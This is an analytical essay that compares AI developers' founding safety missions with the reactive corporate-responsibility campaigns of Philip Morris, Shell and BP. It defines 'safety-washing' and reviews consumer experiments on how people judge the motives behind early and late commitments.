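# Safety as a Founding Mission versus Corporate Responsibility Adopted under Public Pressure

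## Founding missions, late responsibility and safety-washing defined

Companies sometimes promise to do more for society than the law requires. Some make this promise late, after the public has learned of harm they caused, and tobacco and oil companies are the usual examples. Others make it from the start, because their founders gave a social purpose as their reason for starting the company. The Body Shop, a cosmetics chain, and Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker, grew out of their founders' ethics. OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of artificial intelligence (AI), professed a concern for safety before either had a product to sell. Critics now accuse both of failing to live up to that concern, and often call this "safety-washing".

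The cigarette maker Philip Morris is an especially clear case of late responsibility. In 1998 it and three other tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 American states US$206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the company's internal documents, calls this the largest payment to the public by any industry. In July 1999 a Florida jury in the Engle case, a class action by smokers, found that the tobacco companies had fraudulently conspired to produce a dangerous product, according to the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids in *The Verdict Against the Tobacco Companies* (2000). That October Philip Morris began its first corporate image campaign, under the slogan "Working to make a difference: The people of Philip Morris". It began a second in July 2000, one day after the Engle trial ended in punitive damages. Both campaign dates come from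 *Tobacco Companies’ Public Relations Efforts*, a chapter in a US National Cancer Institute monograph. According to Robert Dreyfuss in The American Prospect, the company spent more than $60 million on good works in 1999 and $100 million a year on the campaign advertising them.

Anthropic had no such record. Its founders explain in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. They also argued that useful safety research had to be done on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because smaller models did not show the problems that worried them most. So they wanted an institution that could build large models and still put safety first.

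### Responsibility before and after the harm

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the umbrella term for what both companies were doing, but scholars have never agreed on what it covers. *Corporate Social Responsibility Research* (Rupp, Aguinis and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions from half a century of management journals. One, from McWilliams and Siegel (2001), covers actions that appear to further some social or environmental good, beyond the firm's interests and what the law requires. The European Commission's 2011 definition is broader: "the responsibility of enterprises for their impacts on society". As the Austrian environment ministry (BMLUK) relays it in *Definition of the European Commission*, this definition treats obeying the law as a precondition of responsibility, and its wording does not make the rest voluntary.

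For comparing Philip Morris with Anthropic, the most useful definition of corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does or says about its effects on society beyond what the law requires. The definition includes what a company says because so many of the disputes are about statements. It doesn't require the company to act beyond its own interests, because that would exclude the tobacco industry's most ambitious CSR programme, which Philip Morris ran to improve its image. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2012) quotes confidential company documents that describe the 1999 programme as an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris".

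Researchers divide CSR by its timing. In *Perceived Organizational Motives and Consumer Responses to Proactive and Reactive CSR*, Groza, Pronschinske and Walker (2011) call CSR proactive when a company takes it up before consumers have received any negative information, and reactive when a company takes it up to protect its image after someone has reported irresponsible conduct. Only the second definition includes a motive, which makes it awkward to ask whether a late commitment could be sincere. It is better to define both terms by timing alone. A proactive commitment comes before any harm or criticism is public, and a reactive one comes in response to it.

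Even so, the distinction is not always clear. Philip Morris had been giving money away for decades before 1999. Dreyfuss notes that its partnership with the Whitney Museum in New York began in 1967, not long after the US surgeon general's first report linking smoking to cancer. The scale of the advertising was new in 1999. Reactive campaigns also don't always come late. According to Dorfman and colleagues, soda makers launched large CSR campaigns at the first signs of public anger over obesity, while tobacco companies waited decades after the public outcry against them to launch concerted campaigns.

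"Proactive" needs a similar qualification in Anthropic's case. The company committed to safety early in its life, before it had harmed anybody. But people had been worrying about AI for years by then, and several of the founders had already led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model, so the commitment did not come especially early in their careers.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

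The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved money on laundry as a result. The word now has an official meaning in European finance. The European Union's three financial supervisors use it for statements or actions that do not "clearly and fairly reflect" how sustainable a company or product is, according to ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023). The supervisors also said that greenwashing can be intentional or unintentional, Retail Banker International reported.

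Adam Scholl proposed the parallel word for AI in *Safetywashing* (July 2022), a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warns that the figures come from a book hostile to the company. He argued that as AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend) attracts more money and talent, more people will have a reason to portray their projects as more favorable to alignment than they are.

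His one example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface that lets one program call another). The company described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company reasoned that the work would gather feedback about people's preferences and make it easier for AI systems to act in the physical world, as people often wish they could. He thought the project would probably do harm. He admitted that he had spoken to nobody there and had only read its website, so he could not say whether its founders believed what they wrote.

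Lizka Vaintrob published a longer treatment, *Beware safety-washing*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. She found Scholl's post only after drafting her own. She defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. Her examples are more institutional than his. A company might pick whichever approach to safety is convenient, say "safety" when it means that its chatbot is polite and unbiased, or start a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. She also lists promoting the idea that safety concerns are crazy, which seems out of place, since a company that mocks these concerns isn't pretending to share them.

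Neither author can claim the first use. A commenter on Scholl's post recalled often hearing "safety-washing" while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on the chat service Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched for the word beforehand and found little. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the recollection is quite believable because anyone who knows "greenwashing" could easily come up with "safety-washing".

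It is unclear whether safety-washing requires an intent to deceive. Scholl thinks deception marks the central cases of greenwashing, yet he is sure that people who earnestly care put up some of those hotel towel signs. He is suspicious of the incentive, since hotels might care less about water if it cost less. Vaintrob writes of companies that "might want to overstate" their focus on safety, which suggests a motive, but she defines safety-washing by the false impression it creates. In a footnote, she relays how a magazine article sorts people who "wash" AI ethics. Some do it out of ignorance, some let good motives slip, some spin the truth, and some brazenly lie, though only the liars clearly fit the popular picture of washing.

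Researchers have since given the word a narrower meaning in which intent matters even less. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply it to organisations that present capability gains as safety gains, and expect it from developers who treat safety as box-ticking. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how easily this can happen. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then ranked the same models on tests the field treats as measures of safety and checked how closely the two rankings agreed.

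On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions meant to measure alignment with human preferences, scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A developer can therefore raise such a safety score just by training a bigger model, and report the rise as progress on safety without lying. The models tested were from 2024 and earlier, and the result shows only that the benchmark makes safety-washing possible, not that any particular laboratory has done it.

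Safety-washing, in the sense that covers all these uses, means presenting a company or its work as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so proving safety-washing doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

A second difficulty is that the term "safety-washing" presupposes a standard of safety. A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the accusation may become a "bludgeon" against people with a different view. The commenter thought the case for AI wiping out humanity was flimsy and considered work on biased or faulty systems to be safety work in the plainest sense. Vaintrob conceded that she did not want more bludgeons, but she distinguished people who hold that view from those who choose to work on bias because it is easier and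 then call it "AI safety".

In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology also made the charge of safety-washing, against the international summit on frontier AI that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Dobbe takes his standard from safety engineering in fields like aviation and nuclear power. He considers a "safe frontier model" a contradiction in terms because nobody understands such complex software well enough to vouch for it. On this view, talk of catastrophic future risks makes companies look safe while present harms go unchecked. Dobbe therefore treats as safety-washing work that some of Vaintrob's readers would call real safety, and the reverse is nearly true as well.

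### Other names for the gap

Three other terms describe how a company can fail to live up to its mission without anyone intending to fool the public.

Mission drift is a gradual move away from a founding purpose, usually towards revenue, without anyone deciding to deceive. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

Strategic compromise means knowingly giving up part of a commitment in the belief that this serves the mission better. Anthropic described such a trade-off in 2023. Building frontier models might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but the company believed that staying far behind the frontier would slow research it considered vital.

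A sincere disagreement is one between people who all want safety but differ on what it requires. Dobbe and the founders of Anthropic may well disagree in this way.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company, and so can safety-washing. If a company has drifted from its old mission but still advertises it, the company misrepresents itself, even if the drift was innocent. Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what the people in charge knew and when.

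### Sincerity, conduct and exposure

People who argue about mission-founded companies tend to conflate three questions: whether the founders meant what they said, whether the company does what they said, and whether outsiders can find out.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Scholl guesses that the hotel towel signs do the environment a little good on balance, and they do so whether or not the manager cares about water, so a hotel can act decently without being sincere. Drift can also lead a company to stop acting on commitments its founders sincerely made.

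Outsiders can't always find out what a company is trying to achieve. Litigation revealed what Philip Morris wanted from its image campaign by forcing the company's internal papers into the open. Dorfman and colleagues suspected soda makers of similar aims, such as heading off regulation, but had no cache of internal documents to check, so they inferred the aims from the tactics. The soda makers may have been more innocent than Philip Morris, or their aims may just have been harder to document.

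*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later released models that did. If this is right, the company's conduct departed from that impression, but the leaders could still have been sincere when they gave it. It is also hard to hold a company to an impression. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about when it would develop more capable models, and to let an independent organisation evaluate them. Such commitments don't show whether a company's leaders are sincere, but outsiders can check whether the company keeps them.

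### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and independent boards

Founders retire, sell the company or lose votes, and their successors do not have to share their commitment to the mission. Some founders therefore try to write the mission into the company's legal structure.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. In the United States, a state attorney general can take a charity to court for abandoning that purpose, but members of the public mostly cannot. A nonprofit may also control a for-profit company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and used this arrangement to raise money from investors.

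Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors must also consider the people the company's conduct affects, but the statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how directors balance these interests. Someone the company has harmed who owns no shares cannot bring such a suit.

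An independent board consists of people who neither run the company nor depend on its owners for their income. Its powers depend on the document that created it. Ben & Jerry's got its independent board through a contract when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, and the contract gave the board authority over the social mission. Such a board can do what its contract allows, provided someone is willing to go to court to enforce it.

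## Tobacco and oil companies that turned to responsibility after exposure

Philip Morris, Shell and BP went into business to sell cigarettes and oil. Their founders gave them no social mission that a charter or an independent board could have protected. The companies began to talk about responsibility decades later, usually while under attack, although some of their pledges came earlier, or were less defensive, than people tend to remember.

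### The Frank Statement of 1954

The tobacco industry made its best-known promise about health 45 years before Philip Morris began its image campaign. In 1953 newspapers widely reported experiments on mice that linked smoking with cancer. Philip Morris and other cigarette companies and trade associations responded on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans.

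*TIRC Announced*, held in an archive of industry papers at the University of California, San Francisco, reproduces the text. The sponsors said they believed their products were not harmful to health. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate with public health officials. They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would take advice from scientists with no stake in the cigarette business.

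This commitment was a reaction to bad news, but it came early in the public controversy. A Gallup poll that month found that 41% of Americans thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and the US surgeon general did not report on the question for another ten years. Some of the sponsors may have believed what they signed. According to Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, many of its officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to turn out false.

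But they had reasons to doubt it. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at another sponsor, R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A document from the files of Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that helped create the research committee, describes the industry's only problem as "confidence, and how to establish it".

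The sponsors did not keep their promises, whatever they believed in 1954. The committee's original advisory board had no member known to favour the view that smoking caused disease. In a 1989 survey of scientists who held grants from the committee's successor, only one in six thought their research had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. In 1954 George Weissman, a Philip Morris vice-president, had gone further than the advertisement and promised that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow". In the early 1990s the company's top managers seriously discussed leaving the tobacco business, but decided to work on its image instead. As late as 1998 the chairman, Geoffrey Bible, said he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

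### Philip Morris's image campaign

By that time Philip Morris was losing in court and in the opinion polls, and it began to make concessions. In October 1997 the company told a US Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions" and promised to stop debating the matter outside litigation, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The settlement with the states came a year later. In October 1999, the month of the first image advertisements, the company acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases, but it did not say that it agreed. When a shareholder treated this as a confession, the company denied, in a letter written on its behalf to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that the website was a public admission that cigarettes cause illness.

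The company went on spending more on advertising its charity than on the charity itself. *Tobacco Companies' Public Relations Efforts* reports that the company gave $125 million in 2000 and spent $142 million advertising those gifts. One television commercial, which cost an estimated $1 million, dramatised a delivery to Kosovar refugees of macaroni and cheese worth about $125,000. Corporate advertising, together with the advertisements against youth smoking, came to $317.5 million in 2000, more than three times what the company spent on advertising Marlboro, its best-selling cigarette (excluding price discounts and in-store promotions).

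The planning papers are much better evidence of the campaign's purpose than these damaging figures, since food banks and shelters did get real money and plenty of companies advertise their good deeds. Staff called the programme PM21, short for "Philip Morris in the 21st Century", and described its purpose as "societal alignment", meaning bringing the public's opinion of the company closer to the company's view of itself. They aimed it at African Americans, Hispanics, "opinion leaders" and "active mothers", and wrote out the thoughts they hoped an active mother would have: that the company sold risky products but had got its act together and was doing something for children. They also prepared for "firestorm" scenarios, such as a state attorney general denouncing the advertisements as a public relations scam.

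PM21 partly worked by the standard its planners had set. The company's pollsters found that the share of adults with a favourable opinion of Philip Morris rose from 26% in September 1999 to 38% in August 2001. Among African Americans it rose from 18% to 40%. Unfavourable opinions barely changed, from 41% to 42%, so the campaign seems to have won over people who had no view of the company rather than its critics. The parent company renamed itself Altria in January 2003.

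### The youth smoking prevention programme

The campaign against youth smoking was also part of PM21. Philip Morris launched it in 1998 with a budget of $100 million. One set of advertisements, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke.", was aimed at children aged 10 to 14, and a second urged parents to talk to their children about smoking. In court, company witnesses cited the size of the budget as proof that the company was serious.

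They could tell the court that 90% of 10- to 14-year-olds had seen the advertisements, but the company had not assessed whether fewer of those children smoked. Outside researchers studied the effects. Henriksen and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which Californian teenagers watched prevention advertisements from tobacco companies, anti-smoking advertisements from a health foundation, or advertisements about drunk driving. Those who saw the tobacco companies' advertisements were more sympathetic to the industry afterwards. Other research linked the advertisements aimed at parents to stronger approval of smoking and intentions to smoke among older adolescents.

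Internal papers searched by Anne Landman, Stanton Glantz and a colleague offer one explanation for why a company would spend $100 million on a programme without checking whether it worked. Philip Morris's criteria for the success of its youth programmes included fewer laws restricting or banning cigarette sales and the passage of laws that favoured the industry, as summarised in Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002). *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of Philip Morris's later efforts to help smokers quit, adds that researchers have found such programmes also gave companies a defence in litigation and drew money away from prevention work that confronted the industry.

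The memo about new laws dates from 1991, seven years before "Think. Don't Smoke.", so it can't prove what the later campaign's managers wanted. But industry records from the 1990s show that companies kept measuring press coverage, awareness and corporate image rather than how many teenagers smoked, as one would expect if the purpose had stayed the same.

The "Think. Don't Smoke." advertisements stopped in 2002, although similar ones appeared on MTV in Europe and Australia. In 2012 the surgeon general concluded that the companies' programmes had "not demonstrated an impact" on smoking among young people, as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

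### Shell after 1995

Shell responded to its critics much faster. Early in 1995 it had the British government's approval to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy at the end of April, German drivers boycotted Shell's filling stations, and on 20 June the company dropped the plan, before the sinking could do any harm. In September Greenpeace apologised for badly overstating how much oil was on board.

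Shell faced a far more serious controversy in Nigeria, where the Ogoni people of the Niger Delta had been campaigning since 1990 against pollution from oil production, much of it Shell's. On 10 November 1995 Nigeria's military government hanged nine Ogoni men, including the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. Critics accused Shell of complicity, which it denied. In 1997 the company added support for human rights and sustainable development to its business principles, and in 1998 it began publishing reports on its social and environmental record.

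The delta remained polluted after the pledge. In 2011 the United Nations Environment Programme published a survey of Ogoniland that included 15 sites Shell's Nigerian subsidiary had recorded as cleaned up. Ten still had pollution above the subsidiary's own limits.

### BP from 1997 to 2026

BP changed its position on climate without a similar scandal to push it. On 19 May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, argued at Stanford University that companies should consider climate policy once the danger "cannot be discounted", rather than wait for conclusive proof. The rest of the industry was still publicly sceptical. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quoted an anonymous industry figure as saying, "He's out of the church." In *A fractured future* (2013), Browne attributed a similar phrase to the American Petroleum Institute. He also recalled that other chief executives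 had asked whether he had lost the plot, while some campaigners accused BP of greenwash. Shell stayed in the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against limits on emissions, until 1998.

Browne promised less in his *Climate Change Speech* (1997) than its reputation suggests. BP's own operations, including its chemical plants, released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year. The fuel its customers burned brought the total to around 95 million. His firmest commitments, such as monitoring emissions and ending routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas), applied to the 9 million. For the other nine-tenths, he offered only the hope of a "substantial reduction" over time. He wanted BP's solar business to reach $1 billion in sales within a decade, but said of alternative energy, "That is not instead of oil and gas. It is additional." He expected world demand for oil to grow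 and told the audience that this growth would be very profitable for efficient companies.

BP kept the part of the promise it could most easily control. It set a target of cutting emissions from its operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases* approvingly reported that it reached the target eight years early. Environmental Defense was not a neutral judge, because it had worked with BP on emissions trading and counted the company as a member of its climate partnership, but BP had still met a specific, voluntary target.

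In July 2000 BP adopted a green and yellow sunburst as its logo and began to advertise itself as "Beyond Petroleum". According to Devex, supporters used the phrase as a name for the whole era, while critics saw it as greenwashing. The critics had a point, because a driver who had seen only the slogan could reasonably have believed that BP was moving out of oil, when the Stanford speech had made clear that it meant to keep expanding. BP was still in the oil business in 2010, when its Deepwater Horizon rig disaster killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The following year it decided to close its solar business.

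In 2020, under a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, BP made a second and much bolder promise. It committed to reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 or sooner and to shrinking its main business by cutting oil and gas output by 40% between 2019 and 2030. ESG Dive reported that by 2023 BP had reduced the planned cut to between 20% and 30%, arguing that the world still needed the oil and gas.

In February 2025 BP almost entirely abandoned its planned cut in oil and gas production. Its new goal for 2030 was 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day, up from a previous target of 2 million, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025). Actual output in 2024 was 2.36 million. According to eNCA's *BP ditches climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*, BP also raised its spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year, cut more than $5 billion a year from cleaner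 energy and dropped emissions targets, though it said it had cut emissions by more than expected.

Murray Auchincloss, who had succeeded Looney, blamed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a change of mood among governments and markets. "We went too far, too fast," he said, according to Riviera. Investors had been pushing in the same direction. World Oil's *bp halts shareholder buybacks as new CEO prepares upstream-focused turnaround* mentions pressure from the activist fund Elliott Investment Management, and early in 2026 BP renewed its emphasis on oil and gas. Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive that April, has kept that emphasis, according to The Irish Times' *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline* (2026).

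### Late, defensive, or both

| Episode | Harm | Public knowledge | Pledge | Breach or retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Statement | Lung cancer deaths rising since the 1930s | Wide publicity in 1953 | January 1954 | Public denial of the harm into the late 1990s |
| Philip Morris's campaigns | The same, after 45 more years of sales | Surgeon general's report in 1964; internal papers in the 1990s | Youth programme in 1998, image campaign in 1999 | End of "Think. Don't Smoke." in 2002 |
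| Shell, Brent Spar | None yet | Spring 1995 | June 1995 | None |
| Shell, Nigeria | Decades of oil pollution | Ogoni campaign from 1990; executions in 1995 | 1997 | Pollution still present at "clean" sites in 2011 |
| BP, first pledge | Decades of emissions | First United Nations climate science report in 1990 | May 1997 | Solar closure in 2011 |
| BP, second pledge | The same, with higher world emissions | The same | 2020 | 2023 and 2025 |

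Only Philip Morris's campaigns of the late 1990s closely match the popular view that companies turn to responsibility after exposure. The campaigns came decades after the public learned that smoking was harmful, and the company's own documents show that it ran them to defend itself. Dorfman and colleagues find the same motive across the tobacco industry.

The Frank Statement was just as defensive but came early, and the companies broke it more thoroughly than any other pledge in the table. Speaking early may earn a company credit with the public, an effect researchers have tested with fictitious tobacco companies, but in 1954 it did not keep the sponsors honest. The early date helped them, because a promise to pay for more research sounded reasonable while the science was still in dispute, and it let them put off deciding what to do if the results were bad.

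BP's position in 1997 is harder to classify. It acted before its rivals and without being forced by a court or regulator, but it was late relative to the science, since governments had signed a climate treaty five years before. Browne gave a commercial reason, telling his audience that "when our customers are concerned, we'd better take notice", though he may also have been sincerely worried about the climate. No lawsuit has made BP's files on climate strategy public on the scale of the tobacco archives, so there is much less evidence about its motives than about Philip Morris's.

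### Holding a late adopter to its word

Philip Morris was founded to sell cigarettes, so critics can't accuse it of betraying its founding purpose. The same is true of BP. When its managers talk of returning to the "core" business, they mean oil and gas, and they can present ending a climate pledge as a sensible correction.

Critics can still compare a late adopter with the pledge it made, which works well when the pledge has a number and a date. BP met its 2010 target for its own operations and abandoned its 2030 target for output, and critics can establish both facts without guessing at motives. But the verdict depends heavily on which pledge they choose. The 2025 reset broke the 2020 promise but is compatible with the 1997 speech in which Browne said that alternative energy would come on top of oil and gas. Whether the reset contradicts "Beyond Petroleum" depends on what the slogan meant,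 which BP never had to specify. BP had also chosen these standards for itself, so it could withdraw them when they became expensive.

A standard based on the harm itself is harder for a company to withdraw. One test is how much of the harm a pledge would remove if the company kept it in full. BP's firmest commitments of 1997 covered about a tenth of the emissions that Browne counted. Another test is whether the harm fell. Philip Morris could show that children had seen its smoking-prevention advertisements, but a prevention programme is meant to reduce the number who smoke.

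Courts can also impose a standard. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had covered up the risks of smoking and marketed cigarettes to children for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. She ordered them to publish corrections in newspapers and on television at their own expense. The companies appealed, and according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, the first corrections did not appear until November 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement.

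## Experiments on how people judge early and late responsibility

When Philip Morris began advertising its charity in 1999, few viewers knew the campaign's purpose as recorded in its planning papers, so they had to guess why a cigarette company was telling them about food banks. Psychologists call such guesses attributions. An attribution may be wrong, but it strongly affects what observers think of the company.

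Consumer researchers have run many experiments on how people judge companies' motives, and several compare companies that began socially responsible work before a scandal with companies that began afterwards. Participants typically read a short article or advertisement about a company, usually an invented one, and then rate the company and its motives, in most cases on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Guessing at motives

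People tend to take behaviour at face value and assume that someone who does a good deed is a good person. But once they have reason to suspect a hidden motive, they consider other explanations and become less willing to credit anyone with good character. They also learn less about a person from good deeds than from bad ones, because social pressure pushes everyone towards behaving well and a person who does a bad deed has acted in spite of it.

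These findings come from research on how people judge each other. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz applied them to companies in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (2006). They expected that a company with a bad reputation would run into trouble if it advertised its charity, because the advertising would give the public an obvious reason to be suspicious.

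People can also attribute several motives to a company at once. Groza and colleagues measured three: acting on values, because the company's owners and employees believe in the cause; acting strategically, to win and keep customers; and giving in to stakeholders who expect the company to do something. Earlier research had found that consumers like companies that act on their values, don't much mind strategic motives because they know companies need customers, and dislike good works that look forced.

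### Good works before and after the harm

In their first experiment, Groza and colleagues gave 115 American undergraduates an article about a fictional company, the Mayetta Food and Beverage Corp. In one version the company volunteered money to remedy an environmental problem, while in the other it had caused the problem and its good works were part of its response. Students rated the company's motives as much more values-driven when it had volunteered (4.78) than when it had caused the problem (3.10). They also liked the company more in the volunteer version, by more than two points, and were more willing to buy its products.

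Participants rated the proactive company's strategic motives at 5.70, higher than they rated its values and higher than the 4.89 they gave the reactive company for strategy. Apparently they thought the proactive company believed in the cause and also expected to profit from it, and they did not hold the profit against it. If people think about AI companies in the same way, a laboratory can sell its products aggressively without the public concluding that its mission is a sham.

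About half of the difference in liking disappeared once the researchers controlled for the motives that students attributed to the company. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that acting early helps a company largely because it makes the company look sincere. The researchers only measured the attributed motives and didn't manipulate them, so a student who liked Mayetta for some other reason might have rated its motives generously.

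A second experiment, with 271 other students, produced an even wider gap in values, 5.19 against 2.91. This time some students believed the article came from the company's website and others believed it came from The New York Times. The source made little difference to the proactive company's values score, which averaged about 5.3 on its own website and 5.1 in the newspaper. The reactive company scored about 2.6 on its own website and 3.2 in the newspaper, so a company that acts late apparently does better when someone else reports it.

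Neither experiment isolates the effect of timing. The reactive company had damaged the environment and the proactive one had not, so the students may have been reacting to the damage rather than to the timing of the good works. The comparison is realistic, because real companies that act late have usually done some harm first, but it can't show how people would judge two companies that had done equal damage and spoke at different times.

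### A cigarette maker that supports cancer research

Yoon and colleagues looked more closely at guilty companies by telling 128 students about Zenet, a fictitious Belgian cigarette maker. One group read nothing about good works. The others read that Zenet was a major supporter of either cancer research or environmental protection, and that this information came from either Zenet's own advertising or an independent organisation that rates companies.

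A second experiment, with 124 students, replaced Zenet with the real oil company Exxon and the rating organisation with a newspaper. The researchers described Exxon as the worst company in its industry on the environment, and told the students afterwards that the information was incorrect. Environmental protection was the cause related to Exxon's business, and cancer research was the unrelated cause. The students rated both companies from 1 (extremely unfavourable) to 7 (extremely favourable).

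| What students learned | Zenet | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| No good works | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, from the company's advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from the company's advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Good works made the companies' image worse when the company itself advertised its support for a cause that its business harmed. They improved the companies' image when the cause was unrelated to the business and the news came from somebody else. The other two combinations made no reliable difference.

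All the groups that read about good works strongly believed that the company wanted to improve its image, rating that motive at about 6.5 out of 7 regardless of the cause or the source. So that suspicion alone isn't enough to spoil the effect of good works. People seem to take the motive for granted and then ask whether the company also cares about the cause, and they are not easily convinced when a cigarette maker advertises its concern about cancer.

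Support for a cause can be more convincing when a company gives more than it spends on advertising the gifts. In a third experiment, with 139 students, Zenet again advertised its support for cancer research, but this time the students also learned how much it had spent on each. When it gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on advertising, they rated it 4.17, compared with 3.27 from students who knew of no giving. When it gave $2.1 million and spent $18.3 million on advertising, the rating fell to 1.63. A maker of nicotine patches with a good reputation was rated 5.65 by students who knew of no giving, 6.30 when it gave the larger amount, and 4.21 when it spent the larger amount on advertising.

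Philip Morris's own polls found that more people liked the company after its campaign, although in 2000 it spent more on advertising its gifts than on the gifts. By the standard of these experiments, the campaign should have failed. One likely reason it did not is that the students saw the spending figures, in tables that ranked the company against others, while television viewers did not. Another is that food banks are unrelated to smoking, and advertising an unrelated cause did not hurt Zenet. The experiments fit the company's youth smoking programme better. That programme was directly related to its business, and Yoon and colleagues mention that it drew criticism from consumers as well as activists.

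An AI company that advertises its safety research is also promoting the cause closest to its business. Its position differs from Zenet's, because the advertising hurt companies that students already disliked. Yoon and colleagues wondered how a company with an excellent reputation, such as Ben & Jerry's, would fare. They guessed that it could advertise more for each dollar it gave without harm, up to some point, but they did not test this.

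### Conduct that contradicts the claim

As far as the students knew, the early adopters in these experiments had kept their word. *Corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) examined companies whose conduct contradicted their statements about social responsibility. Participants read a company's statement and a report of its conduct, and the researchers varied which came first. They then measured perceived hypocrisy, the belief that a company claims to be something it is not.

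Wagner and colleagues found that people perceived more hypocrisy when a company claimed to be responsible before behaving badly than when it made the claim afterwards. On this measure alone, a company that expects to fall short would do better to delay the claim.

Companies should not necessarily keep quiet, because people blame them for more than hypocrisy. A firm that pollutes a river and has never mentioned the environment is not much of a hypocrite, but people can still despise it for the pollution.

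According to Groza and colleagues, the Wagner paper showed that a company reacting to bad news could reduce the damage by keeping its message abstract. The likely reason is that a concrete claim commits the company to particular conduct, so readers can easily see when it has done something else, whereas an abstract claim leaves room to argue about whether the company has kept to it.

If the same is true of claims made in advance, that is a problem for people who want AI companies to make specific, checkable commitments, because a company that cares only about its reputation and thinks it may fall short should prefer vague ones. It might also keep quiet about real achievements. Chen, Hang and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, cite research which found that some companies avoid publicising their membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index,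 a well-known environmental certification, for fear of looking hypocritical. They also cite scholars who think critics are too hard on companies that fall short. These scholars argue that announcing an ideal the company hasn't reached may help bring about change, because it gives people something to hold the company to.

### How an early commitment gains and loses trust

The results seem to conflict. Groza's students preferred the company that acted early, while Wagner's participants thought worse of the company that spoke early. Groza and colleagues nevertheless cite the Wagner paper as evidence that consumers respond badly to reactive responsibility. Consumers could respond badly to it and still find a late claim less hypocritical than an early one.

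The results fit together if one follows a company over time. Suppose it commits to protecting the environment before anyone has accused it of anything. People have little reason for suspicion, so they mostly believe the commitment and give the company credit for its values. Groza's students rated Mayetta at this stage.

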